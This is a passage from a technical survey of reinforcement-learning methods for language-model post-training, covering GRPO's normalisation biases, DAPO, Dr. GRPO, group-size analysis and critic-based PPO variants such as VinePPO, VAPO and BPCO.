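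Comparing REINFORCE with the policy gradient that uses a critic isolates the critic's contribution better, since neither method bootstraps, clips or uses groups. REINFORCE's moving-average baseline is a single number for all prompts, yet it did at least as well as the critic's separate predictions for every prefix. The win rates differed by only 0.3 to 3 points, and a win rate near 50% on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Either the critic's predictions were poor or variance was not limiting learning. Llama's dialogue responses averaged at most about 100 tokens under every method, and some later studies report that critics do help on much longer tasks.

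Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulated preferences without checking them against human judgements, and did not study overoptimization of the reward model. If a method raises the reward model's score faster, the policy could also start exploiting the model's errors sooner.

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) later tests the single-action view directly, though not RLOO, by comparing PPO training in which an action is a whole response, a sentence, a shorter segment or a token. Training on the shorter segments, each with its own learned reward, worked better than training on whole responses, but not every finer division did, and the sentence version produced noticeably longer responses. Using the segment reward model to give only one reward per response worked slightly worse than using an ordinary reward model. The gain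 therefore seems to depend on rewards within the response, which provide information that neither RLOO nor PPO gets when the only preference reward comes at the end.

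## Scaling rewards within a group of samples

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic, as RLOO does, but it also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems. They dropped the critic to save memory and computing power, and because it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one.

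### The GRPO objective

For each prompt, the old policy generates a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|y_1|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|y_G|}\right)\right],$$

where $S_i$ is a sum over the tokens of response $i$:

$$S_i=\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big\}, \qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

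From the inside outwards, the terms are:

- $\hat A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response has the same advantage.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$, and the minimum is PPO's clipping rule.
- $k_{i,t}$ is the k3 estimate of the KL divergence, which GRPO puts in the loss.
- $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of a response, where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens.
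- $1/G$ averages over the group, and the expectation averages over prompts and groups.

DeepSeekMath makes only one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Apart from the KL term, the gradient is the average over the group of $\hat A_i\,U_i/|y_i|$, where $U_i$ is the summed score of response $i$.

Four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean reward of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.

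| Response | Reward | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

As in the previous section, subtracting the mean gives the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$, because the group mean is $\big(R_i + (G-1)b_i\big)/G$, where $b_i$ is the RLOO baseline. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64, for which this factor is almost 1. In the group of four, dividing by the standard deviation then multiplies every advantage by 2.31. This doesn't change how the four responses compare with each other, but it changes how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts.

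### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeekMath trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with a learned reward model and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). It also rose on two Chinese test sets, although the training questions were all related to GSM8K and MATH. The baseline is the same model before reinforcement learning, so these results show that the training helped but not whether PPO would have done better.

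*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward for each reasoning step. It normalizes the step rewards over the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after it.

GRPO became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose report later appeared in *Nature*. In its list of contributions, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics, and Zhibin Gou with proposing a large clipping range that improved GRPO's performance.

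The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used GRPO. The team first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning and only rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its responses were hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore alternated two rounds of supervised fine-tuning with two rounds of GRPO, and added reward models for helpfulness and safety in the second GRPO round. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that R1's post-training took about 147,000 GPU-hours.

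### Dividing by the response length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO's two divisions distort the gradient, and that the division by length could partly explain why R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training. Many researchers had taken the longer responses as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

In the policy gradient, a response's multiplier applies to the sum of its token scores. GRPO applies it to their average, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Similarly, each token in a correct answer receives a larger increase when the answer is short. Training therefore creates an incentive for longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones.

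The length of a given response doesn't depend on the parameters, so by the log-derivative identity, multiplying scores by $(R-V)/|y|$ follows the gradient of the average of $(R-V)/|y|$, with $V$ held fixed. Subtracting the baseline now changes the objective, because it rewards long wrong answers relative to short wrong ones. Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a problem, each with its own logit, and $V$ is 0.25. The last two columns show the average change in each logit, with length measured in hundreds of tokens.

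| Response | Tokens | Probability | Without length division | With length division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 0.25 | +0.188 | +0.061 |
| Short, wrong | 100 | 0.375 | −0.094 | −0.073 |
| Long, wrong | 1,000 | 0.375 | −0.094 | +0.012 |

With the division, the long wrong answer becomes more probable because its penalty is tiny and it gains some of the probability that the short wrong answer loses.

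Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the standard deviation and replaces the length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. It then differs from RLOO only by the factor $(G-1)/G$, so Han and Hu consider the two practically equivalent.

Liu and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and no KL penalty. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward's improvement slowed. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers on five test sets, with about the same reasoning performance. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining showed a similar difference in length. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, these comparisons can't separate their effects, although the length division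 is the more likely cause of longer responses.

It is less clear how much the division affected R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero's responses to 500 MATH questions with those of the pretrained model it started from. The average correct response grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas a strong bias toward long wrong answers should have lengthened the incorrect ones more. However, the averages exclude responses that reached the length limit, which may include the longest wrong answers.

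Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, even though the PPO objective doesn't include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where dividing by length is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Removing the division doesn't necessarily change other findings about GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only correct responses with training on only incorrect ones, and reports the same performance trends with and without the length bias.

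### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues also object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose responses are almost all correct or almost all wrong, because the rewards for those prompts have a small standard deviation. Davis and Recht worked out what GRPO maximizes with this scaling in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025).

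Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$. In a very large group, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Leaving aside the division by length, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,U\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

because $\mathbb{E}[R\,U]$ is the gradient of the expected reward, which is $p$, and the baseline averages to zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of any function $h(p)$ is $h'(p)\,\nabla p$. GRPO therefore maximizes the function whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That function is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$:

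$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p = 2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

For a single prompt this makes no difference to the goal, since raising $p$ always raises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. With many prompts, it changes how much each improvement counts. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to the objective, while raising one from 50% to 51% adds 0.020. An update that moved one prompt from 1% to 2% and another from 50% to 47% would lower the total success rate by two percentage points but still raise GRPO's objective. The function is symmetric, so going from 98% to 99% also adds 0.083, and the division favors very easy prompts as much as very hard ones.

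These weights hold only for very large groups. Davis and Recht also give a formula for finite groups, from which one can calculate the average factor that multiplies $\nabla p$:

| Group size | Factor at 1% success | Factor at 50% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 3.73 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 64 | 6.74 | 1.98 | 3.40 |
| Unlimited | 10.05 | 2.00 | 5.03 |

Dividing by the standard deviation hardly favors any prompt when groups have four samples. A group of four with one success has a standard deviation of 0.433, not much below the maximum of 0.5, while a group of 64 with one success has a standard deviation of 0.124. The distortion is therefore strongest in large groups such as DeepSeekMath's, where the group mean is also most accurate.

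Other scaling rules lead to other objectives. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximizes the log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Fine-tuning on only the correct responses and averaging over them approximately maximizes $\log p$, which favors hard prompts but not easy ones.

### Reasons to keep the division

The division introduces a bias if the goal is to maximize the average success rate on the training prompts, but that average itself depends on which prompts the developers happened to collect. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain $p$. They note that all of them have the same optimum for a model that can solve every prompt, and they expect the best choice to depend on the task.

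One practical reason to divide by the standard deviation is that prompts with little reward spread have small gradients. If the parameter is the logit of the success probability $p$, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.0099 at 1%. The division raises these to 0.5 and 0.0995. The harder prompt's gradient is then 5 times smaller instead of 25 times smaller, so the policy can learn from it sooner. But the division also amplifies the noise from rare successes, so faster learning is not guaranteed.

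Dividing also makes the updates independent of the reward's scale. If a reward model's outputs were all twice as large, the advantages would be the same and the learning rate would not need retuning. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would also achieve this. As Liu and colleagues note, that is more common in reinforcement learning, and it scales every prompt in the batch by the same factor.

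### Groups with identical rewards

When all responses in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero, as in RLOO. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Apart from any KL term, the group contributes nothing to the gradient, whether its answers are all correct or all wrong.

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the probability that all $G$ responses in a group get the same right-or-wrong reward is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With 16 responses, this is almost zero for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 19% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 85% for one it solves 99% of the time. So as the policy improves, more of each batch is wasted.

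DAPO is an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that changes GRPO in several ways. One change, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call dynamic sampling in *DAPO*, is to keep generating groups until the batch contains only prompts with mixed groups, meaning those with both correct and incorrect responses. This filtering leaves the average direction of the update the same, even though it keeps prompts of medium difficulty more often. If a fraction $m$ of a prompt's groups are mixed, filtering multiplies how often the prompt appears by $m$. It also makes the average gradient of the prompt's remaining groups $1/m$ times as large, because the discarded groups contributed zero, so the two factors cancel. Filtering does change the number of useful groups in a batch, and therefore the size and noise of the step.

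The extra generation uses more computing power, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions. But Yu and colleagues say that the slowest responses usually determine how long a batch takes, and that their run needed fewer steps. Resampling can't help with problems the policy never solves. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these a critical challenge for methods that rely on the final reward, since DAPO filters them out.

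### Averaging over tokens and the DAPO ablation

DAPO also replaces the separate average for each response with one average over all the tokens in the group. With $S_i$ again as the sum over the tokens of response $i$, the change is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|y_1|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|y_G|}\right) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{|y_1|+\dots+|y_G|}.$$

Every token in a group now has the same weight, so long wrong answers no longer receive a smaller penalty per token than short ones. Yu and colleagues introduced this change after finding that the old average did too little to discourage gibberish and repetition in very long responses. Length still has some effect, because in the formula as written, a prompt with long responses has a larger divisor than one with short responses. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

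DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128, rather than 0.012, before clipping removes its gradient. Yu and colleagues made this change because their policy's outputs were becoming nearly identical. They also left responses that reached the length limit out of the loss, since penalizing a response for being cut off could punish sound reasoning. They later added a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 as a response lengthens from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens.

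They trained Qwen2.5-32B with 512 prompts per batch, 16 responses per prompt and 16 gradient updates per batch. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts, as they added each change to the previous ones:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + excluding cut-off responses | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
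| + averaging over tokens | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% |

DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model, and DAPO needed half as many training steps. Of the 20 points gained over plain GRPO, 8 came with dynamic sampling and 9 with the two changes for overlong responses. Averaging over tokens added only 1 point, but Yu and colleagues say it made training more stable. Because each change was added on top of the earlier ones, a different order could have given different gains. The test has only 30 problems, so a difference of a point or two means little.

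DAPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, and the ablation doesn't test removing this step. The *Yuan3.0 Flash* model report (2026) describes unstable training with DAPO on large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

### The gradient as a U-statistic

Zhou and colleagues study how accurate the group mean is as a baseline. Their main results apply to GRPO without importance ratios, the KL penalty or division by the standard deviation, which makes it RLOO or Dr. GRPO.

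A U-statistic is an average of the same symmetric function over every pair, or every larger subset, of a sample. The sample variance is one example, since it equals the average of $\tfrac12(x_i-x_j)^2$ over all pairs. The gradient estimate has the same form:

$$\hat g = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j} \tfrac12\,(R_i-R_j)(U_i-U_j).$$

Each term is the RLOO estimate from two responses, so the estimate for a larger group is the average over all its pairs. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, three of the six pairs compare the correct response with a wrong one. The other three have equal rewards and contribute nothing. If all the rewards in a group are equal, no pair contributes.

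Statisticians have studied U-statistics since the 1940s, and a standard decomposition splits this one into three uncorrelated parts. The first is the true gradient. The second is the sampling error that would remain even with the exact value $V(x)$ as the baseline, which Zhou and colleagues call the oracle estimator. The third is the additional error from estimating the baseline. For one prompt, the expected squared error is therefore

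$$\frac{\text{oracle variance}}{G} + O\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}\|U\|^2}{G^2}\right).$$

As the group grows, the additional error shrinks faster than the oracle's own error, so a large group does almost as well as a perfect critic of the prompt. In the earlier example with rewards of 11 and 10, the exact baseline had zero variance, so all of RLOO's error was additional error, which fell by a factor of six when the group grew from two responses to four.

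Zhou and colleagues checked the result on 500 arithmetic questions with versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Using the group mean as the baseline was far more accurate than using no baseline. With 8 responses, its error was close to the oracle's, and with 32 or 64 the two were almost indistinguishable.

### Choosing the group size

Larger groups leave room for fewer prompts. With $B$ prompts per batch, Zhou and colleagues show that the error depends on

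$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG^2},$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ is the oracle variance and $c_3$ reflects the error in the baseline. If the total number of responses $N = BG$ is fixed, this becomes $(c_1 G + c_2 + c_3/G)/N$, which is smallest at

$$G^* = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

The best group size depends on the model and the prompts, but not on the total number of responses or the length of training. The minimum is also quite flat. If $c_3$ is 1,024 times $c_1$, the best group size is 32, and halving or doubling it raises the sum of the first and third terms by only 25%.

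The experiments are better evidence for a flat minimum than for any particular group size. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per batch and group sizes from 4 to 128, repeating each setting five times. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting. Groups of 64 did best with 1,024 or 2,048 responses per batch. With 4,096, groups of 128 did best, but accuracy ranged only from 76.7% to 77.6% across group sizes.

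### Assumptions behind the optimality claim

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the group mean is asymptotically optimal, which means that as the group grows, no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a smaller error. The comparison excludes critics that predict a different value at each prefix, so the result doesn't show that GRPO is better than PPO.

The proof also assumes that, for a given prompt, the squared norm of the score is uncorrelated with the reward. Without this assumption, the value need not be the best baseline, as the earlier two-response example showed. The assumption is doubtful for reasoning too. Longer responses tend to have larger summed scores, so if wrong answers to a prompt tend to be longer, the squared norm will be correlated with the reward.

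Extending the claim from the gradient to the final policy requires further conditions. One is that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible one, so a poor policy must have a substantial gradient. Razin and colleagues found that gradients are instead small on prompts where nearly all responses earn the same low reward. A supplement to the paper extends the error formula to GRPO with reward scaling, importance ratios and a KL penalty, but a small error around GRPO's average update doesn't imply that this update is the gradient of average accuracy.

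## Learned critics for long responses

Group methods give every token in a response the same multiplier, which adds noise in long responses. A critic could reduce this noise because it predicts a value at every prefix. But when researchers first used PPO to train models on long reasoning, the critics were poor and training often collapsed. Between 2024 and 2026, several research teams traced these failures to specific parts of the method and found ways to fix them.

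### How well critics rank the next step

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the critics of models trained with PPO on mathematics problems. They generated 256 continuations from each partial solution and used the average reward as the true value. The critic of their 7-billion-parameter model came within 0.05 of this value for at most 65% of partial solutions. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance.

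The critics nevertheless did well on the usual measure of quality, explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

This is 1 for a critic that predicts every return exactly and 0 for one that always predicts the same number. The critics in the experiments had values between 0.7 and 0.9.

A critic can reach a high explained variance just by predicting how hard each problem is. Suppose the policy solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance of the reward is 0.25 overall but only 0.09 for any one problem. A critic that predicts 0.9 or 0.1 from the prompt alone has an explained variance of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, yet it assigns the same value to every possible next step.

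*Unlocking the Critic* reports the probability that a well-trained critic assigns a higher value to a correct response than to an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. After 256 tokens, this probability was 0.958 across all problems. For two responses to the same problem, it started near 0.5 and reached 0.84 only at 4,096 tokens. A group's mean reward already measures a problem's difficulty, so a critic improves on it only if it can also compare attempts at the same problem.

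### Fresh continuations

VinePPO replaces the critic with more samples, like the "vine" variant of TRPO that gave it its name. At the start of each reasoning step, the policy generates $K$ new continuations, and their average reward estimates the value. With one reward at the end, the advantage of a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\hat A = \hat V_{\mathrm{MC}}(s') - \hat V_{\mathrm{MC}}(s),$$

and every token in the step receives it. The gradient is unbiased even when $K$ is 1. The continuations from $s'$ average to its true value, and those from $s$ don't depend on which step the policy took next.

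The estimates are still noisy. With the default $K$ of 9, an estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17 when the true value is 0.5. It can't come within 0.05 of that value, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 for 70% to 90% of partial solutions. Much of this accuracy must therefore come from partial solutions whose success or failure was already nearly certain.

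VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both GSM8K and MATH, with both a 1.1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model, and about one-third with the smaller one. Since the two algorithms differed only in their value estimates, these results are good evidence that estimating advantages accurately within a response helps.

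The method needs much more computation for longer responses. If each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original response and $K$ is 9, a response with 10 steps needs extra text equal to about 50 complete responses, and one with 100 steps needs about 450. A learned critic avoids generating this extra text because a single pass through the network gives its predictions at every token.

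*FOCUS* (2026) combines the two approaches for language model agents by using sampled continuations to correct a learned critic at selected states. Its rule for choosing those states reduced the error faster than random selection did, even with critics that predicted a constant or random values.

### Why PPO collapsed

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. Under ordinary PPO, its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They blamed the common practices of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model and setting the GAE $\lambda$ to 0.95.

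As in Huang and colleagues' example, a critic copied from a reward model starts with values that are far too low early in a response, so the early tokens get advantages that are too high. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes the policy favor short responses.

The effect probably comes from the choice between continuing and stopping. An error that depends only on position cancels in the choice between two ordinary tokens, because both lead to the same next position. But the end token replaces the critic's next prediction with the actual reward. If the early predictions are far too low, stopping at once has a larger advantage than continuing.

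The low $\lambda$ also means that almost none of the final reward reaches early tokens. In a 1,000-token response, the last residual has a weight of $0.95^{999}$, or about 5.6 × 10⁻²³, in the first token's advantage, so that advantage comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens.

This would be harmless if the critic were exact, but the same $\lambda$ also slows the critic's learning. PPO usually trains the critic toward $\hat V(s_t) + \hat A_t$. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, this target for an early token contains almost none of the observed reward, so the critic learns mainly from its own predictions slightly later in the response. Information about the outcome therefore takes many updates to reach the early tokens.

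### Critic pretraining and separate values of λ

The first repair is to train the critic before the policy. A fixed policy generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards from every prefix. Yuan and colleagues found that this pretraining stopped the collapse in response length, and that 100 steps of it worked better than 50 or 150.

They also used different values of $\lambda$ for the two models. With $\lambda$ at 1, the critic's target is simply the observed return, so its own errors no longer enter the target. The policy keeps a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. The table shows accuracy on AIME problems when the critic's $\lambda$ is 1:

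| Policy's λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

In the same experiments, ordinary PPO reached 5.6% and GRPO reached 35.8%. A policy with $\lambda$ at 0.95 can therefore learn well even though the final reward has almost no direct weight for most tokens. The critic supplies that information instead, if it was trained on actual outcomes.

Yuan and colleagues also claim that any value function can be used here without biasing the policy gradient. Their derivation shows this only for the baseline, not for the later value predictions that GAE uses when $\lambda$ is below 1.

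### Adapting λ to the response length

A fixed $\lambda$ looks ahead over the same number of tokens in every response. The weights on the residuals add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 tokens' worth at 0.95. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made this sum proportional to the response length $l$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

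The weight of the final residual at the first token is then about

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}\right)^{l} \longrightarrow e^{-1/\alpha}$$

for long responses. The setting $\alpha$ therefore fixes a minimum weight for the observed outcome, and Wei and colleagues note that this minimum is nearly independent of length. Different training systems have chosen very different values:

| System | α | λ for 1,000 tokens | λ for 10,000 tokens | Limit of the first token's weight |
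|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAPO | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| BPCO | 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| SAO | 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

In VAPO, the final reward still has almost no direct effect on the first token. The benefit must come from looking further ahead, which for a 10,000-token response means 500 tokens instead of 20. A critic's predictions may hardly change over 20 tokens, so their errors can easily hide real progress, while a change over 500 tokens is easier to detect.

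VAPO combines this rule with the earlier repairs and several changes from DAPO. The researchers removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without group sampling | 55% |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| Without averaging over tokens | 53% |
| Without the higher upper clipping limit | 46% |
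| Without length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| Without separate λ for policy and critic | 33% |
| Without critic pretraining | 11% |
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |

Removing each of the three repairs to advantage estimation caused one of the four largest drops in score. DAPO had reached 50% with the same base model, but the whole difference can't be attributed to the critic, because VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses. VAPO still reached 54% without this imitation. It also generates 16 responses per prompt, so its results don't show that a critic can replace group sampling.

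### Building a stable critic in six steps

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) developed a method (BPCO) that needs only one response per prompt. They tested each change on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound training method should reach nearly 100% reward on such a small set, so a lower reward indicates a fault in the optimization. They also tracked accuracy on the 2025 AIME to detect overfitting.

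The starting point was PPO with $\lambda$ at 1 for both the policy and the critic. The training reward rose and then collapsed. The first change replaced PPO's limit on the importance ratio with a limit on the change in the token's probability:

$$|\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the response. This rule, called DPPO, treats rare and common tokens more evenly and made training stable. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again, because the critic's errors could now bias the policy gradient. Qi and colleagues kept this setting as a stress test for the next changes.

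The second change limited the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. Critics usually output any real number $z$, and here they predicted values well outside the range from 0 to 1. BPCO converts $z$ with an arctangent:

$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan z\right).$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, a $z$ of 1 gives a value of 0.75 and a $z$ of 10 gives 0.97. The extreme predictions disappeared, and the training reward approached 1 even with $\lambda$ at 0.99.

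Next, they trained the critic on the observed rewards, as Yuan and colleagues had done, while keeping the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.99. Training became faster and more stable. Before this change, the critic's explained variance had been close to 1, but only because it was measured against targets that contained the critic's own earlier predictions. The critics for simulated robots had the same problem.

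The fourth step was to stop normalizing advantages over each batch. Suppose the policy solves 99% of its problems and the critic always predicts 0.99. A wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.99, but dividing by the batch's standard deviation of about 0.1 changes it to −9.95. At a success rate of 50%, the same calculation gives −1. Normalization therefore keeps the updates large when the policy has little left to learn. Removing it left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on the AIME.

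In the fifth step, the critic received the prompt, the partial response and the reference answer, which the policy did not see. The training reward rose faster and the critic's explained variance increased, but the policy also overfit the small set of training problems sooner, so AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then declined.

The sixth step replaced the fixed $\lambda$ with the length-adaptive rule, this time without showing the critic the answer. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME accuracy fell after an early peak. With $\lambda$ set to 1, it avoided this decline but learned more slowly. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 gave the best compromise.

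The first step suggests that the critic was not the only cause of instability. With $\lambda$ at 1, an inaccurate critic adds noise but no bias, yet PPO still collapsed until its clipping rule changed. *Unlocking the Critic* attributes the instability to the policy updates. Its training runs failed with 2 to 16 updates per batch but were stable for hundreds of steps with one update on the full batch. Because these runs also used a $\lambda$ of 1, they don't contradict Yuan and colleagues' explanation of what happens at 0.95.

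### Why the critic may receive the answer

Giving the critic the answer may seem like cheating, but the policy never receives it as input. The answer affects training only through the number that multiplies each token's score. Write $z$ for the extra information and $u_t$ for the score of the next token. If $z$ is independent of that token once the prefix $s_t$ is known, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s_t, z)\, u_t \mid s_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s_t, z) \mid s_t\big]\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_t \mid s_t\big] = 0.$$

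The proof is the earlier one for baselines with one more input. A reference answer meets the condition because it is fixed before the policy generates anything. It doesn't change the true value function, since the prompt already determines the correct answer, but it makes that function easier to learn because the critic can compare a partial solution with the answer instead of solving the problem.

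The critic must not receive the response's reward or later tokens, because it could then predict the reward exactly, which would leave the policy with no learning signal. Giving the critic the answer also doesn't remove the bias from bootstrapping when $\lambda$ is below 1, as in BPCO.

In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tested this idea with $\lambda = 1$, so the extra information could help only by reducing variance. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku. The critic with extra information did better than an ordinary critic and, where there were groups, better than the group mean. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic received the solved grid. Without that grid, a critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid was still correct.

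For the programs, the extra information was the other three responses in the group and their rewards. These also meet the condition because the policy generates them independently. The RLOO baseline is therefore a special case of such a critic that only averages the other responses' rewards.

### Larger experiments with BPCO

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with a strong critic-based method that already used observed rewards as targets and the adaptive $\lambda$, but normalized advantages and did not limit the critic's predictions. They also compared it with Dr. GRPO using 16 responses per prompt. All the methods used DPPO and the same total number of responses.

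| Training task | Model | Compared with the earlier critic | Compared with Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,300 mathematics problems | 1.5 billion parameters | better | better |
| About 17,000 mathematics problems | Qwen3-30B-A3B | better | better |
| About 17,000 mathematics problems | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | better | about equal |
| Open-ended prompts with rubrics | Qwen3-4B-Base | faster and slightly better | faster, similar at the end |

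On the larger set of mathematics problems, removing the limit on the critic's predictions slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy. Normalizing the advantages made only a small difference, perhaps because the policy was still far from solving all the problems. This time, giving the critic the reference answer improved AIME accuracy as well as training speed. Official solutions also helped a little, although only 7,300 of the problems had them.

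The rubric task is closer to ordinary RLHF. A second language model judged each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Giving the critic the same list made it more accurate, as measured by explained variance, but did not improve the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for a more accurate critic to help.

BPCO requires a known range of rewards. Checkers and rubrics provide one, but a reward model trained on human comparisons can output any number, so developers would have to choose limits for it. The experiments comparing BPCO with other methods use the same number of responses for each method but don't count the memory and computing power needed to train the critic.

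### Testing whether a critic helps

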